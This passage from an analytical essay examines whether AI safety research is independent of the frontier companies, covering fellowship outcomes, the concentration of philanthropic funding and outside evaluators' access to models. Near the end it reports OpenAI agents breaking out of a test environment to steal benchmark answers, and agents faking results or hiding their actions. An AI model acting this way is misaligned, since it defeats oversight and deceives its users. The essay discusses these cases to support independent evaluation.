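MATS's 80 percent covers alumni at every kind of employer, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's 35 percent. A MATS alumnus who joins Anthropic's alignment team counts as a success in both figures. MATS also reports that about 10 percent of alumni have co-founded AI safety startups, including Apollo Research. These founders may matter more than their share of alumni suggests, because they create jobs for other outside researchers.

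An analysis of MATS's 2025 alumni survey covers 106 people, but its categories overlap too much to be of much use here. In the most recent cohort it covers, 94 percent supposedly work at an AI safety organization and 100 percent at a frontier lab. People who are doing well are also more likely to answer such surveys.

In the same survey, 32 people said the program had helped them improve their research or technical skills, 30 mentioned a stronger resume, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A reference from a company researcher probably helps most with applications to that company, so the choice of mentors can make alumni more likely to join AI companies even when those companies provide no funding.

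*Where do AI safety fellows go?* is an independent review of 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS. About 80 percent still worked in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits, which would put at least 40 percent of all the fellows at nonprofits. In reply to a reader's question, the author estimated that about 4.5 percent, or 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams.

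These results are encouraging for anyone who fears that training programs mainly supply staff to the frontier AI companies, but they are rough. The author produced them quickly, using AI tools and personal judgment, and found people through LinkedIn, where perhaps a third to a half of alumni mention their fellowship. People who leave the field have less reason to mention it. If every MATS graduate missing from the data had left, the share still in safety would be about 40 percent instead of 80 percent. The true share is very likely between the two, and closer to 80 percent.

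About 11 percent of the people in the dataset went on to another fellowship. One reader wondered how many took it mainly for the money and would have been better off with a grant. People in a second or third fellowship count as still working in AI safety, though they have not yet found a long-term position in the field.

Some alumni of philanthropically funded programs go on to build more capable models. In a 2024 survey, MATS listed only three alumni who said they were working on AI capabilities. Two were at Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and one of the two also worked on alignment.

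### When does the outside field gain?

A company fellowship helps the field outside the companies only if more fellows do safety work there afterwards than would have done so without the program. Knowing where fellows work afterwards is therefore not enough to tell whether the fellowship helped.

Suppose a company trains 100 fellows. Afterwards 35 do safety work at the company, 45 do it elsewhere and 20 leave the subject. The 35 is close to Anthropic's figure, and the 45 is an assumption, chosen so that 80 percent stay in safety as at MATS. The net gain depends on what the same 100 people would otherwise have done. Here are two invented possibilities:

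| | With the program | Without it, if most are newcomers | Without it, if most are already in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside safety work | 45 | 25 | 60 |
| Safety work at a frontier company | 35 | 5 | 20 |
| No safety work | 20 | 70 | 20 |
| Net gain to the outside field | | +20 | −15 |
| Net gain to safety research overall | | +50 | 0 |

In both cases the company could truthfully report that 35 percent of its fellows joined it and that more went elsewhere. But the outside field has gained 20 researchers if most fellows were new to it, and has lost 15 to the company if most already worked in it.

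The 100 fellowships would cost about $12.5 million. If the fellows are newcomers, that is $625,000 for each researcher added to the outside field, or $250,000 for each one added to safety research as a whole. The fellows also do a combined 33 or so years of research during the program. Much of it becomes public, which is a benefit even if a company's staff proposed the questions.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's program is closer to the first case. Its pilot was aimed at mid-career technical professionals who wanted to change fields, and the program still requires no background in safety. Most people in the independent dataset had not done an earlier AI safety fellowship either, though that dataset does not cover Anthropic. But selective programs tend to pick people who would have done well anyway. Kidd says MATS participants with research experience do much better than those without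 it, and a mentor with a paper to finish in four months has good reason to prefer experienced applicants.

The program probably increases the total number of safety researchers. Its effect on the number working outside the companies is much less certain, and I would not want to guess whether it raises or lowers that number.

A headcount also gives every researcher equal weight. Anthropic presumably makes offers to the fellows it rates most highly. According to Kidd, safety organizations have money and vacancies but struggle to find good enough people, especially people who can soon lead a team. One researcher on Anthropic's alignment team had 18 people reporting to them. If the field outside the companies gains 20 junior researchers but loses five who would have run their own groups, it may be worse off.

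Hiring fellows can also help outside organizations by reducing how many of their staff the company hires, a benefit that fellows' destinations don't show. Kidd put the growth of Anthropic's alignment science team at about threefold a year, so the company would surely have hired many people without a fellowship, some of them from nonprofits and universities. If the program trained 35 recruits and so kept 10 people at outside organizations, counting those 10 would raise the net gain to 30 in the first case and cut the net loss to 5 in the second. This benefit depends on Anthropic hiring fellows in place of other people rather than using them to grow even faster.

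A fairly simple study could replace much of this guesswork. Anthropic and Constellation could compare the jobs of applicants who narrowly missed a place with those of fellows who narrowly got one, a year or two later. MATS could do the same with the nearly 500 people who reached the last stage for summer 2026 but received no offer. The groups would not be identical, but they would be similar enough to show whether a fellowship adds researchers to the field outside the frontier companies or mostly changes who employs them.

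## How independent philanthropic money is of the companies

MATS and many of the nonprofits its alumni join rely on philanthropists. Such donors can offset the companies' influence if they will fund work the companies would dislike, and if researchers turned down by one donor can try another. In 2026 one couple still supplies most of the philanthropic money, and the largest new fortunes consist of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic.

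### Thirteen funders, or about three

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is the fullest public list of funders and how much they give. Manifund, a website where projects raise money in public, is also one of the funders. The table uses the November 1, 2026 edition. The sums are estimates, many of them best guesses from public information, and they cover policy work and field-building (such as courses for newcomers) as well as research.

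| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Who supplies the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Its stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Major donors it advises |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | The nonprofit itself, which also invests in companies |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100M | More than a dozen donors |
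| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | $64M | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | Several donors |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | Coefficient and others |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | $10M | Jan Beckers, a German technology investor |
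| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Donors who use the site |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Donors to the fund |

The last of these replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026. If the estimates are right, total giving will more than triple in a year, from about $570 million to $1.85 billion.

A common way to measure concentration is to square each funder's share of the total, add up the squares and divide one by the result:

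N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

The "effective number" of funders, N, measures how concentrated funding is. Ten equal funders would give an N of 10. In 2025, Coefficient's share of funding was 72 percent and N was about 1.8. In 2026, Coefficient's share is expected to fall to 54 percent and N to rise to about 3.0. About half of that rise comes from the OpenAI Foundation, without which N for 2026 would be 2.4.

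The 2026 result also depends heavily on Coefficient's $1 billion, which it plans to spend on catastrophic risks in general, not only AI. By November, its public database and its announcements of other large grants accounted for roughly $530 million. If that were the final total, N would be 4.6, but the total will probably rise because Coefficient publishes many grants late.

Some of the 13 organizations share donors. Moskovitz supplied $29 million of SFF's main 2026 round, and Lightcone Commons expected about $5 million from him for its first round. Tallinn also gave to both. Counting that money under the two donors instead of the funds lowers N only slightly, to 2.9. Manifund also warns that some money appears twice, for example when Coefficient gives to BlueDot and BlueDot gives it to someone else.

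N doesn't account for how similarly the funders think. The formula counts two foundations that hire from each other as two funders, even though they may turn down the same proposal for the same reason. The opposite error occurs when a donor lets a dozen people with different views spend the money, because the formula counts only one funder. N also leaves out companies and governments.

### How Coefficient chooses its grants

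Coefficient's staff find most grants through their own research. Grantmakers look for a gap in the field, persuade someone to fill it, investigate the plan and recommend it to senior colleagues. They can also reshape a proposal, for example by asking for a bigger budget for one part of it or by making the second half of the money depend on results. This gives them a lot of influence over what researchers study, although the researchers don't work for them.

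Very few people evaluate AI safety grants. In late 2025, Coefficient had three grant investigators for technical safety research, who evaluated more than $140 million in grants that year, or about $47 million each. The team had directed about $40 million in 2024. A former Coefficient grantmaker estimated in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate AI safety grants for a living, and said good proposals sometimes failed because nobody had time to study them.

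Coefficient also invites applications. Its 2025 request for technical proposals offered about $40 million for work in 21 research areas. This was a much broader list than the three main directions OpenAI named for its Fast Grants, but Coefficient still chose the areas.

Its earlier grants may have been narrower. In one analysis of $28 million of its technical grants from 2024, 68 percent of the money went to evaluations and benchmarks. But some grants were evidently missing from the analysis, because the technical team directed about $40 million in total. Depending on how much of the missing $12 million went to evaluations, their share was probably between 48 and 78 percent. The budget has grown so much since then that the 2024 split is a poor guide to the present one.

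Evaluators produce some of the findings that embarrass companies most, so Coefficient's preference for evaluations doesn't mean it was favoring the companies. But evaluators also rely on access to the companies' models, so even a funder with no ties to a company can choose research that depends on one.

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found new organizations. It published a list of the initiatives it wants, which target what it calls "critical, unsolved AI safety problems that no one owns". It offered from $200,000 for a new idea to $200 million or more for an organization ready to grow. The larger offers are credible because Coefficient recently gave $160 million to an organization called Resolution, more than four times the value of the Alignment Project, and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a nonprofit known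 for its work on AI control.

An organization founded in response to such a call will exist because one funder thought it should, though its founders may be the best people for the job and may disagree with Coefficient on many things. Few other funders could replace a $50 million grant, as SFF's entire main round in 2026 was $63 million.

By early 2025, Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, had stopped funding several kinds of work, including research on whether digital minds could be sentient, many think tanks outside the United States, and groups in the rationalist community, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superhuman AI for longer than almost anyone. Each decision may have been reasonable, and there is no sign that a company asked for any of them. But groups that had relied on Good Ventures still had to find the money elsewhere,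 in a field with an effective number of funders below two.

### Funders that let other people choose

Some donors avoid this problem by giving up part of the choice. SFF uses a procedure called the S-process, which works roughly like this:

1. Several part-time recommenders read the applications.
2. Each recommender states how valuable the first dollars to an organization would be, and how quickly the value of further dollars falls.
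3. The recommenders discuss their estimates and revise them.
4. The funders follow the discussion and decide how far to trust each recommender with their money.
5. A computer program then allocates the money in small steps, each time to the organization where a recommender thinks the next dollar would do the most good.

The S-process favors projects that one recommender loves over projects that every recommender finds acceptable. Suppose five recommenders each control $1 million, and a group wants $300,000 to investigate whether labs keep their safety promises. Four recommenders think the project is pointless, and one thinks it is the best application of the year. The group would get nothing in a majority vote, but in the S-process its one supporter can fund it in full.

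Twelve recommenders worked across three tracks in SFF's 2026 main round. The organizers had expected to recommend between $14 million and $28 million, but the total came to $63.13 million for 115 grants. The Freedom track, which the organizers had expected to be small, was the largest at $31.22 million, so the recommenders' judgments evidently changed where the money went. SFF also has about 40 "speculators" who can approve faster grants between rounds, from budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each.

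Manifund delegates more simply. A donor gives money to a regrantor, who has a budget and a public record of past choices. The regrantor finds a project, or picks one from the proposals on the site, and decides alone whether to fund it. Manifund publishes the grant and can pay within days. One regrantor, Marcus Abramovitch, leads a $500,000 fund that aims to decide within a week. By November 2026, Manifund had moved $7.05 million to about 167 projects that year, an average of $42,000 each.

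The S-process combines many judgments and takes months, while a regrantor can act on a hunch without a colleague's agreement. A regrantor's mistakes waste less money because the grants are small. Lightcone Commons is trying to combine the two approaches. Its 15 evaluators use a version of the S-process, which it hopes to run every month, and selected "direct grantors" can fund urgent projects immediately.

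The evaluators' recommendations don't bind the donors or the organizers. Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company that administers SFF's rounds, wrote that the 2026 process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that the company did not take forward some applications they had recommended. In October, SFF withdrew its recommendation for a grant to the researcher John Wentworth because of public statements it found objectionable.

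SFF, Lightcone Commons and Manifund together expect to give about $117 million in 2026, which is 6 percent of the total in the table. Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation, whose own staff investigate grants, account for 67 percent.

### A charity that owns a quarter of OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, started 2025 with about $14 million. After OpenAI restructured that October, the Foundation held about 26 percent of the company, and by the end of the year it had $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the New York Times on the Foundation's tax filing.

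The stake is probably worth more now. OpenAI raised money in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 26 percent of which would be $325 billion. The real figure is likely to be lower, because new shares sold since the restructuring have presumably reduced the Foundation's percentage. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares later. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

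The Foundation has given away very little of this so far. Its 2025 grants came to about $41 million, nearly all of it for community groups. The head of another foundation called this "embarrassingly small" in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (March 2026), Bret Taylor promised at least $1 billion over the next year for medical research, jobs, communities and "AI resilience", the program that includes safety research. The money is an early part of a $25 billion commitment. WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* points out that this commitment has no time frame.

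By December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out hundreds of millions, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report that also draws on the New York Times. It seems to be keeping its promise, but $1 billion is only 0.6 percent of what it owned at the end of 2025. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5 percent of their assets a year. The OpenAI Foundation isn't a private foundation, but at that rate it would give about $8 billion a year, more than four times what all 13 funders together expect to give in 2026.

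It is unclear how much of the pledge will reach safety researchers. *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, in Sources, reports $100 million for Alzheimer's research and $250 million for work on the economy. In June, Wojciech Zaremba said in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants. These cover biological threats, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people and the safety of models. An equal split among these four areas would give model safety about $33 million, far less than the table's $250 million estimate for the whole resilience program.

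Zaremba makes a good case for outside research. He argues that the companies already invest heavily in model safety, but that the problem also needs independent institutions to evaluate models and public infrastructure to check that they are safe in use. Whether the institutions he funds can be independent of OpenAI depends partly on who selects them. According to the OpenAI Foundation's job listing *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, staff will investigate possible grants and make recommendations to the foundation's board. Taylor chairs that board and also the company's board.

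The Foundation's financial interest in OpenAI is very large compared with its grants. If it funded a study of OpenAI's safety practices that led regulators to impose a rule lowering the company's value by 1 percent, the Foundation would lose about $1.7 billion, based on figures for the end of 2025. That is more than its pledge for the year. Its directors wouldn't lose that money personally, and a charity can decide that its mission is worth the cost, but all the Foundation's plans for curing diseases depend on the same shares.

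### Money from Anthropic

Anthropic's wealth belongs to many people, and most of it has not yet reached charities. The company's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their fortunes. Forbes has estimated that each owns just over 1.8 percent of Anthropic, so their pledges cover about 10 percent of the company. When investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in early 2026, Transformer put the pledges at $37.8 billion. Other employees have also promised shares, and Anthropic has said it will match their gifts.

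Potential buyers were discussing valuing Anthropic at $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion in its planned stock market listing, according to Інше ТВ's *ШІ-гіганта OpenAI оцінили у $1,25 трлн* (2026), a Ukrainian report from November that cites Bloomberg. At the midpoint of that range, the founders' pledges would be worth about $126 billion, or somewhat less if new shares have diluted their holdings. The pledges are not legally binding, and the founders can give to causes other than AI safety. Insiders usually can't sell for several months after a listing, so most of the money is unlikely to arrive before 2027.

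Donors with Anthropic wealth could change the field by giving even a small part of it. If other funders stayed at their expected 2026 level, these donors could reach the 40 percent share of funding that the Moloch post predicted by giving a little over $1.2 billion a year, about 1 percent of the founders' pledges. The prediction looks quite likely to come true unless Anthropic's value collapses or its founders mostly support other causes.

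The effect on concentration would depend on whether the donors choose independently. Suppose the seven founders gave $5 billion a year to AI safety. If they all relied on the same advisers and acted as one funder, N would fall back to 1.8, the same as in 2025, with Anthropic's founders replacing Coefficient as the largest funder. If each gave an equal share and made separate choices, N would rise to about 10. The founders have worked together for years and share an employer, so they would probably be much closer to the first case unless they deliberately hired advisers who disagree.

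Money that depends on one industry can also disappear quickly. In 2022 the crypto exchange FTX collapsed months after its founders' charitable fund began making large grants, and people who had left their jobs to work on AI safety lost the support they had counted on. Anthropic and OpenAI are in a different position from FTX, but their valuations move a lot. Інше ТВ reported that OpenAI hoped to raise money at a valuation of $1.4 trillion and settled for $1.25 trillion after AI shares fell. On a 26 percent stake, the difference comes to $39 billion, about 20 times what the 13 funders expect to give in 2026.

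If recipients of this money persuade governments to slow down frontier AI, they will probably reduce the fortunes that fund their salaries.

### Older donors with shares in the labs

Several established funders also have ties to Anthropic. Tallinn led the company's first large funding round, announced in May 2021. Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now called Macroscopic) also invested. The OpenAI Foundation and the funders connected to these four investors together account for 77 percent of the giving expected in 2026.

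That percentage overstates the funders' dependence on the companies, because an investor from 2021 may have sold or given away the shares since. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook and Tallinn made his first at Skype, so both could have funded AI safety even if Anthropic had never existed. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, would have almost nothing to give without OpenAI. Schmidt is in between, because his wealth comes largely from Google, which owns Google DeepMind.

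Coefficient, which sometimes invests in for-profit companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity, announced a rule in October 2026 that deals with part of this problem. By default, neither it nor Good Ventures keeps the shares, which go to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for bed nets. Coefficient therefore doesn't gain if one of the startups becomes very valuable, and it has no financial reason to oppose a law that would hurt the startup. According to the charity, the investments are expected to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027.

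This rule is clever because Coefficient gives up little by following it and anyone can understand it. As Manifund describes it, the rule covers investments by Coefficient and Good Ventures but not shares that Moskovitz or any other donor owns personally. Those personal shares matter more in Anthropic's case.

Astralis goes further and takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy. No single donor dominates its budget. It still expects to reach about $100 million in 2026, so a strict rule doesn't have to keep a funder small. But once Anthropic's staff start giving, a fund that turns them away could miss the largest source of new money the field has ever had.

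### People who move between funders and companies

The funders also have ties to the companies through their staff. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded and used to run what is now Coefficient, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic in 2025. He no longer chooses Coefficient's grants, but people he hired may still work there, and they would probably find it harder to distrust his new employer than a company run by strangers.

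The OpenAI Foundation has hired from both OpenAI and other philanthropic funders. Zaremba is one of OpenAI's co-founders, and Anna Makanju was one of its vice presidents. Jacob Trefethen, who leads the medical program, came from Coefficient, where he oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants. Michael Belinsky, who had led AI safety grants at Schmidt Sciences, joined in July 2026.

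Hiring experienced grantmakers may make the OpenAI Foundation better and more willing to fund people its founders don't know, but independent funders lose those grantmakers. By November, Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor to Belinsky or announced winners from any of its three 2026 calls for safety research, although decisions on two were due that summer. His departure may not be the reason for the delay. But a field with a few dozen grantmakers can lose a lot when one of them changes jobs, as outside research groups do when a company hires their leaders.

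Paul Christiano's appointment to the OpenAI Foundation's board shows one way to handle such ties. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and later evaluated AI models for the US government. He is keeping his government role, and the Foundation says that in that role he will recuse himself from everything concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal protects the government's decisions, but it also prevents a federal body that tests frontier models from using one of its most qualified advisers for that work.

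### Do shareholders protect their companies?

Tallinn invested early in Anthropic and has published his funding priorities for SFF, which include speed limits on AI development, liability laws, committees with the power to veto projects, and off-switches. Most of these would restrict Anthropic along with its competitors. He is paying $34.10 million of SFF's main 2026 round. He has also promised at least $5 million toward a prize for starting inspections between frontier labs to find security problems before a model's release.

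Tallinn's grants are good evidence that an investor can fund work against his own financial interest. Self-interest could explain support for inspections, because an Anthropic shareholder might welcome safety rules that the company found easier to meet than its rivals did. It is a much worse explanation for support for speed limits and off-switches, which would cost every frontier company revenue.

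Lightcone Commons is similar evidence. Its evaluators include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who think that nobody should build superhuman AI with anything like current methods. Moskovitz and Tallinn, both early investors in Anthropic, are funding the first round, so they are letting some of the company's most severe critics recommend where their money goes. This is a change for Moskovitz, since Good Ventures had stopped funding MIRI. However, Lightcone had not published its grants by November 1, and funders in this kind of process can give some evaluators more weight than others.

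Funders with no known stake in the AI companies also support the companies' critics. The foundation behind the GTR AI Safety Fund has supported The AI Whistleblower Initiative, and Astralis is exploring work on oversight of AI companies.

None of this rules out milder favoritism. SFF's administrators say they won't recommend work that would foreseeably make public debate about AI more inflamed and coarse, and they refuse to work with people who spread calls for violence. The first rule is harder to apply fairly, because a blunt accusation against a company is more likely to look inflammatory than a technical paper about its models. SFF now asks a panel of nine outside organizations for non-binding opinions on disputed grants. It has named four of them, including the Center for AI Safety, which has received money from OpenAI's nonprofit. SFF has been open about the panel's limited powers,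 but the panel would be easier to trust if SFF named all nine members.

Lists of grants to critics can also mislead, because a funder that makes hundreds of grants can easily include a few to critics. A better test would be to sort a funder's grants into those that could hurt the company it has shares in, those that could hurt that company's rivals, and those that could hurt neither. A donor with Anthropic shares who often paid for investigations of OpenAI but never of Anthropic would look biased, even if many critics were on the list. Researchers could try this with SFF, which publishes its recommendations, but not with Longview's private funds. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* says that reports on those funds go only to donors. Longview says this lets it support confidential projects, which may well include work that a company would want to stop.

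The OpenAI Foundation would be the most important funder to test for independence, but so far nobody can, because by November 1 it had not published the resilience grants it described in June and had no way for safety researchers to apply. It does seem relaxed about OpenAI's commercial interests in its community grants. According to the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), the 163 nonprofits that shared $50 million in October may use any company's AI tools, or none. This is weak evidence of independence, though, because a local newspaper that chooses Claude over ChatGPT does OpenAI no noticeable harm.

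Safety research is different because the Foundation not only owns shares in the company but also oversees safety practices across it, through its Safety and Security Committee. An outside researcher who found those practices inadequate would be criticizing the work of the board that approved her grant. The Foundation could reduce this conflict by setting up a separate committee, with no members from either OpenAI board, and giving it a budget fixed for several years and the final decision on model safety grants. Without a safeguard like this, the researchers best placed to accept the Foundation's money are those whose results are unlikely to trouble its board.

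## What outside researchers still need from the companies

The evaluation nonprofit METR is well funded, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. According to its *Featured Research* page, METR accepts no payment for evaluating models, but companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Donors can pay METR's researchers but can't supply a model that a company hasn't released or the record of what that model did inside the company.

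When OpenAI announced its gift to the Alignment Project, it described work that needs frontier models and a lot of compute as "often difficult for independent researchers to explore". Company fellowships don't remove this difficulty. OpenAI gives its fellows API credits but no access to internal systems, and Anthropic's fellows mainly use open models and public interfaces. Fellows can therefore spend months working with a company's mentors with little more access to its systems than a paying customer has.

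### Six levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three depths of access to a model. With black-box access, a researcher can only send prompts and read the output. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals or the ability to train it further, and white-box access opens the internals completely. Charnock and colleagues treat information about the model, such as its training data, separately. Put together, these give roughly six levels:

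| What the researcher has | A question it helps answer |
|---|---|
| Public API | How does the released product behave, and can users get around its protections? |
| API without safeguards | What could the model do for someone who had defeated the protections? |
| Fine-tuning | Does a little extra training bring out a hidden ability? |
| Model weights | What happens inside the model as it produces an answer? |
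| Training data | Where did an ability or a bad habit come from? |
| Internal deployment records | What has the model done inside the company, and how did staff respond? |

Suppose a researcher asks a public model how to make a virus spread more easily, and it refuses. She has learned that the safeguards worked on that prompt, but not whether the model could answer correctly without them. To find out, she needs a version that the company hasn't trained to refuse, with the filters switched off. She also needs it before release if her result is to affect the company's decision.

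Prompting a model is a slow way to find rare behavior, even without safeguards. If a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 100,000 attempts, 1,000 attempts have a 1 percent chance of producing it, and a researcher would need about 300,000 for a 95 percent chance. Companies can shorten the search by revealing log-probabilities, which show how likely the model considers each possible next piece of text. The researcher can use these to calculate the chance of any specific answer without waiting for it to appear. The drawback for the company is that outsiders can also use log-probabilities to work out details of the model's design.

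Fine-tuning can bring back an ability that a model has learned to hide, so it gives a better estimate of the most harm a determined misuser could do. A researcher with access to the weights, the numbers that make up the model, can look for internal signals that the model represents its own statement as false, then alter those signals and see what changes. A company can allow much of this through a special interface that keeps the weights on its servers.

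The last two levels matter most when something has gone wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR thinks outsiders trying to explain such an event would need to be able to rerun the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. A more thorough investigation would also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behavior disappears, which requires permission and a lot of compute.

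Company records can also reveal problems that no outside test would find. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared non-public details. According to The Decoder, METR recorded 44 cases of agents knowingly going against what their users wanted, for example by faking results or hiding what they had done.

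A researcher can have one of the later levels without the earlier ones. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) gives the example of a business that uses another company's model and has logs of what the model did but can't see inside it. Someone who downloads an open model has the whole model but no record of what it did at the company that made it.

Most outside evaluators still have only black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They often have little time, too. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and another with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests but will struggle to design new ones or repeat those that failed.

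Companies have good reasons to be careful. An evaluator who works with several labs could carry one lab's methods to another, and outside organizations can be hacked. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and records of who opened which file. That seems right for a few professional evaluators, but these measures seem much harder to arrange for hundreds of doctoral students.

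### What $15,000 a month of computing buys

Anthropic budgets about $15,000 a month in computing for each of its fellows. That is enough to rent about eight high-end GPUs (the type of chip used to train and run AI models) continuously, at $2.50 an hour each.

Eight GPUs are enough for a lot of useful research. Eight Nvidia H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a fellow could run it, study its internals and fine-tune it with a method that uses little memory. A model with a trillion parameters would need 2,000 gigabytes, so the fellow would have to compress it to about a quarter of that size.

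But eight GPUs cannot train anything close to a frontier model. xAI's Colossus cluster began in 2024 with 100,000 GPUs, and companies have built larger ones since. The fellow's eight GPUs would need about 1,000 years to do the computing that the original cluster could do in a month. Renting 100,000 GPUs for a month at $2.50 an hour each would cost about $183 million, five times the Alignment Project's total funding. Even if none of it went to salaries, the $1.85 billion that philanthropists may give in 2026 would pay for only ten months of rental.

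Public computing can fill part of the gap. Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 GPUs. That is more than 600 times as many as an Anthropic fellow can rent, but only about 5 percent as many as the original Colossus had. Safety researchers also have to share it with researchers in medicine, climate science and many other fields. The United States has run a pilot of its National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) since 2024. The pilot gives researchers computing time and other resources from government agencies and companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

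More public compute would help outside researchers train medium-sized models and study how bad behavior arises during training. But researchers who want to know why a particular version of Claude misbehaved would still need that model and its training history, which only Anthropic can provide.

### Who gives permission

OpenAI and Anthropic run access programs that give API credits to outside researchers, and each company decides which applicants to approve. Credits make experiments cheaper, but they don't by themselves give researchers access to a model's internals or to a version without safeguards.

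Researchers who test a model's safeguards without an invitation may break the company's terms of service, even if they only want to report what they find. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) warned that some researchers feared lawsuits or losing their accounts. The paper asked companies to promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for doing safety research in good faith. Longpre and colleagues thought access programs were a poor substitute because they were underfunded, reached too few kinds of researchers and depended on the companies' interests. A company could instead let universities or other trusted bodies vet the researchers.

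The law has done little to help since then. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for AI research from the federal ban on bypassing digital locks. It found that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from the companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. Some companies' bug-bounty programs protect people who report security flaws, but wider protection for safety research is still voluntary.

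There has been more change in how much the companies offer a few evaluators under contract. These evaluators have permission to do the work but may give up some freedom in return. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that could bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

### Open models as a substitute

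A researcher who downloads an open-weight model can look inside it, retrain it or remove its safeguards without anyone's permission. The developer can't withdraw her copy, so other people can repeat her experiment years later. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were only about four months behind the best closed ones.

For research on methods, such as a new way to detect lying, the freedom of working with open models easily outweighs their four-month lag behind the frontier. The lag matters more to someone studying whether the newest models have started to do something dangerous. If she starts with the best open model and takes eight months to publish, her results will describe a model about a year behind the frontier. They also won't show how a closed model's own training and safeguards work. Developers often keep the training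 data for open models private too.

Researchers who use open models still depend on companies to release them. In July 2025, DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) published the weights of their frontier models, while Google DeepMind and xAI released the weights of only less advanced models, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025). According to the same table, OpenAI provided a public interface for fine-tuning, and Anthropic gave employee-level access to one outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

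### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Later that month, executives of six companies signed a White House document that included a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Evaluators embedded in a company could see training data and internal records that other outsiders can't.

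Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic later said that evaluators need to be financially and operationally independent of the company, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Faculty does not appear to meet that condition.

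METR comes much closer. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction. These terms apply to the highest of three tiers. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

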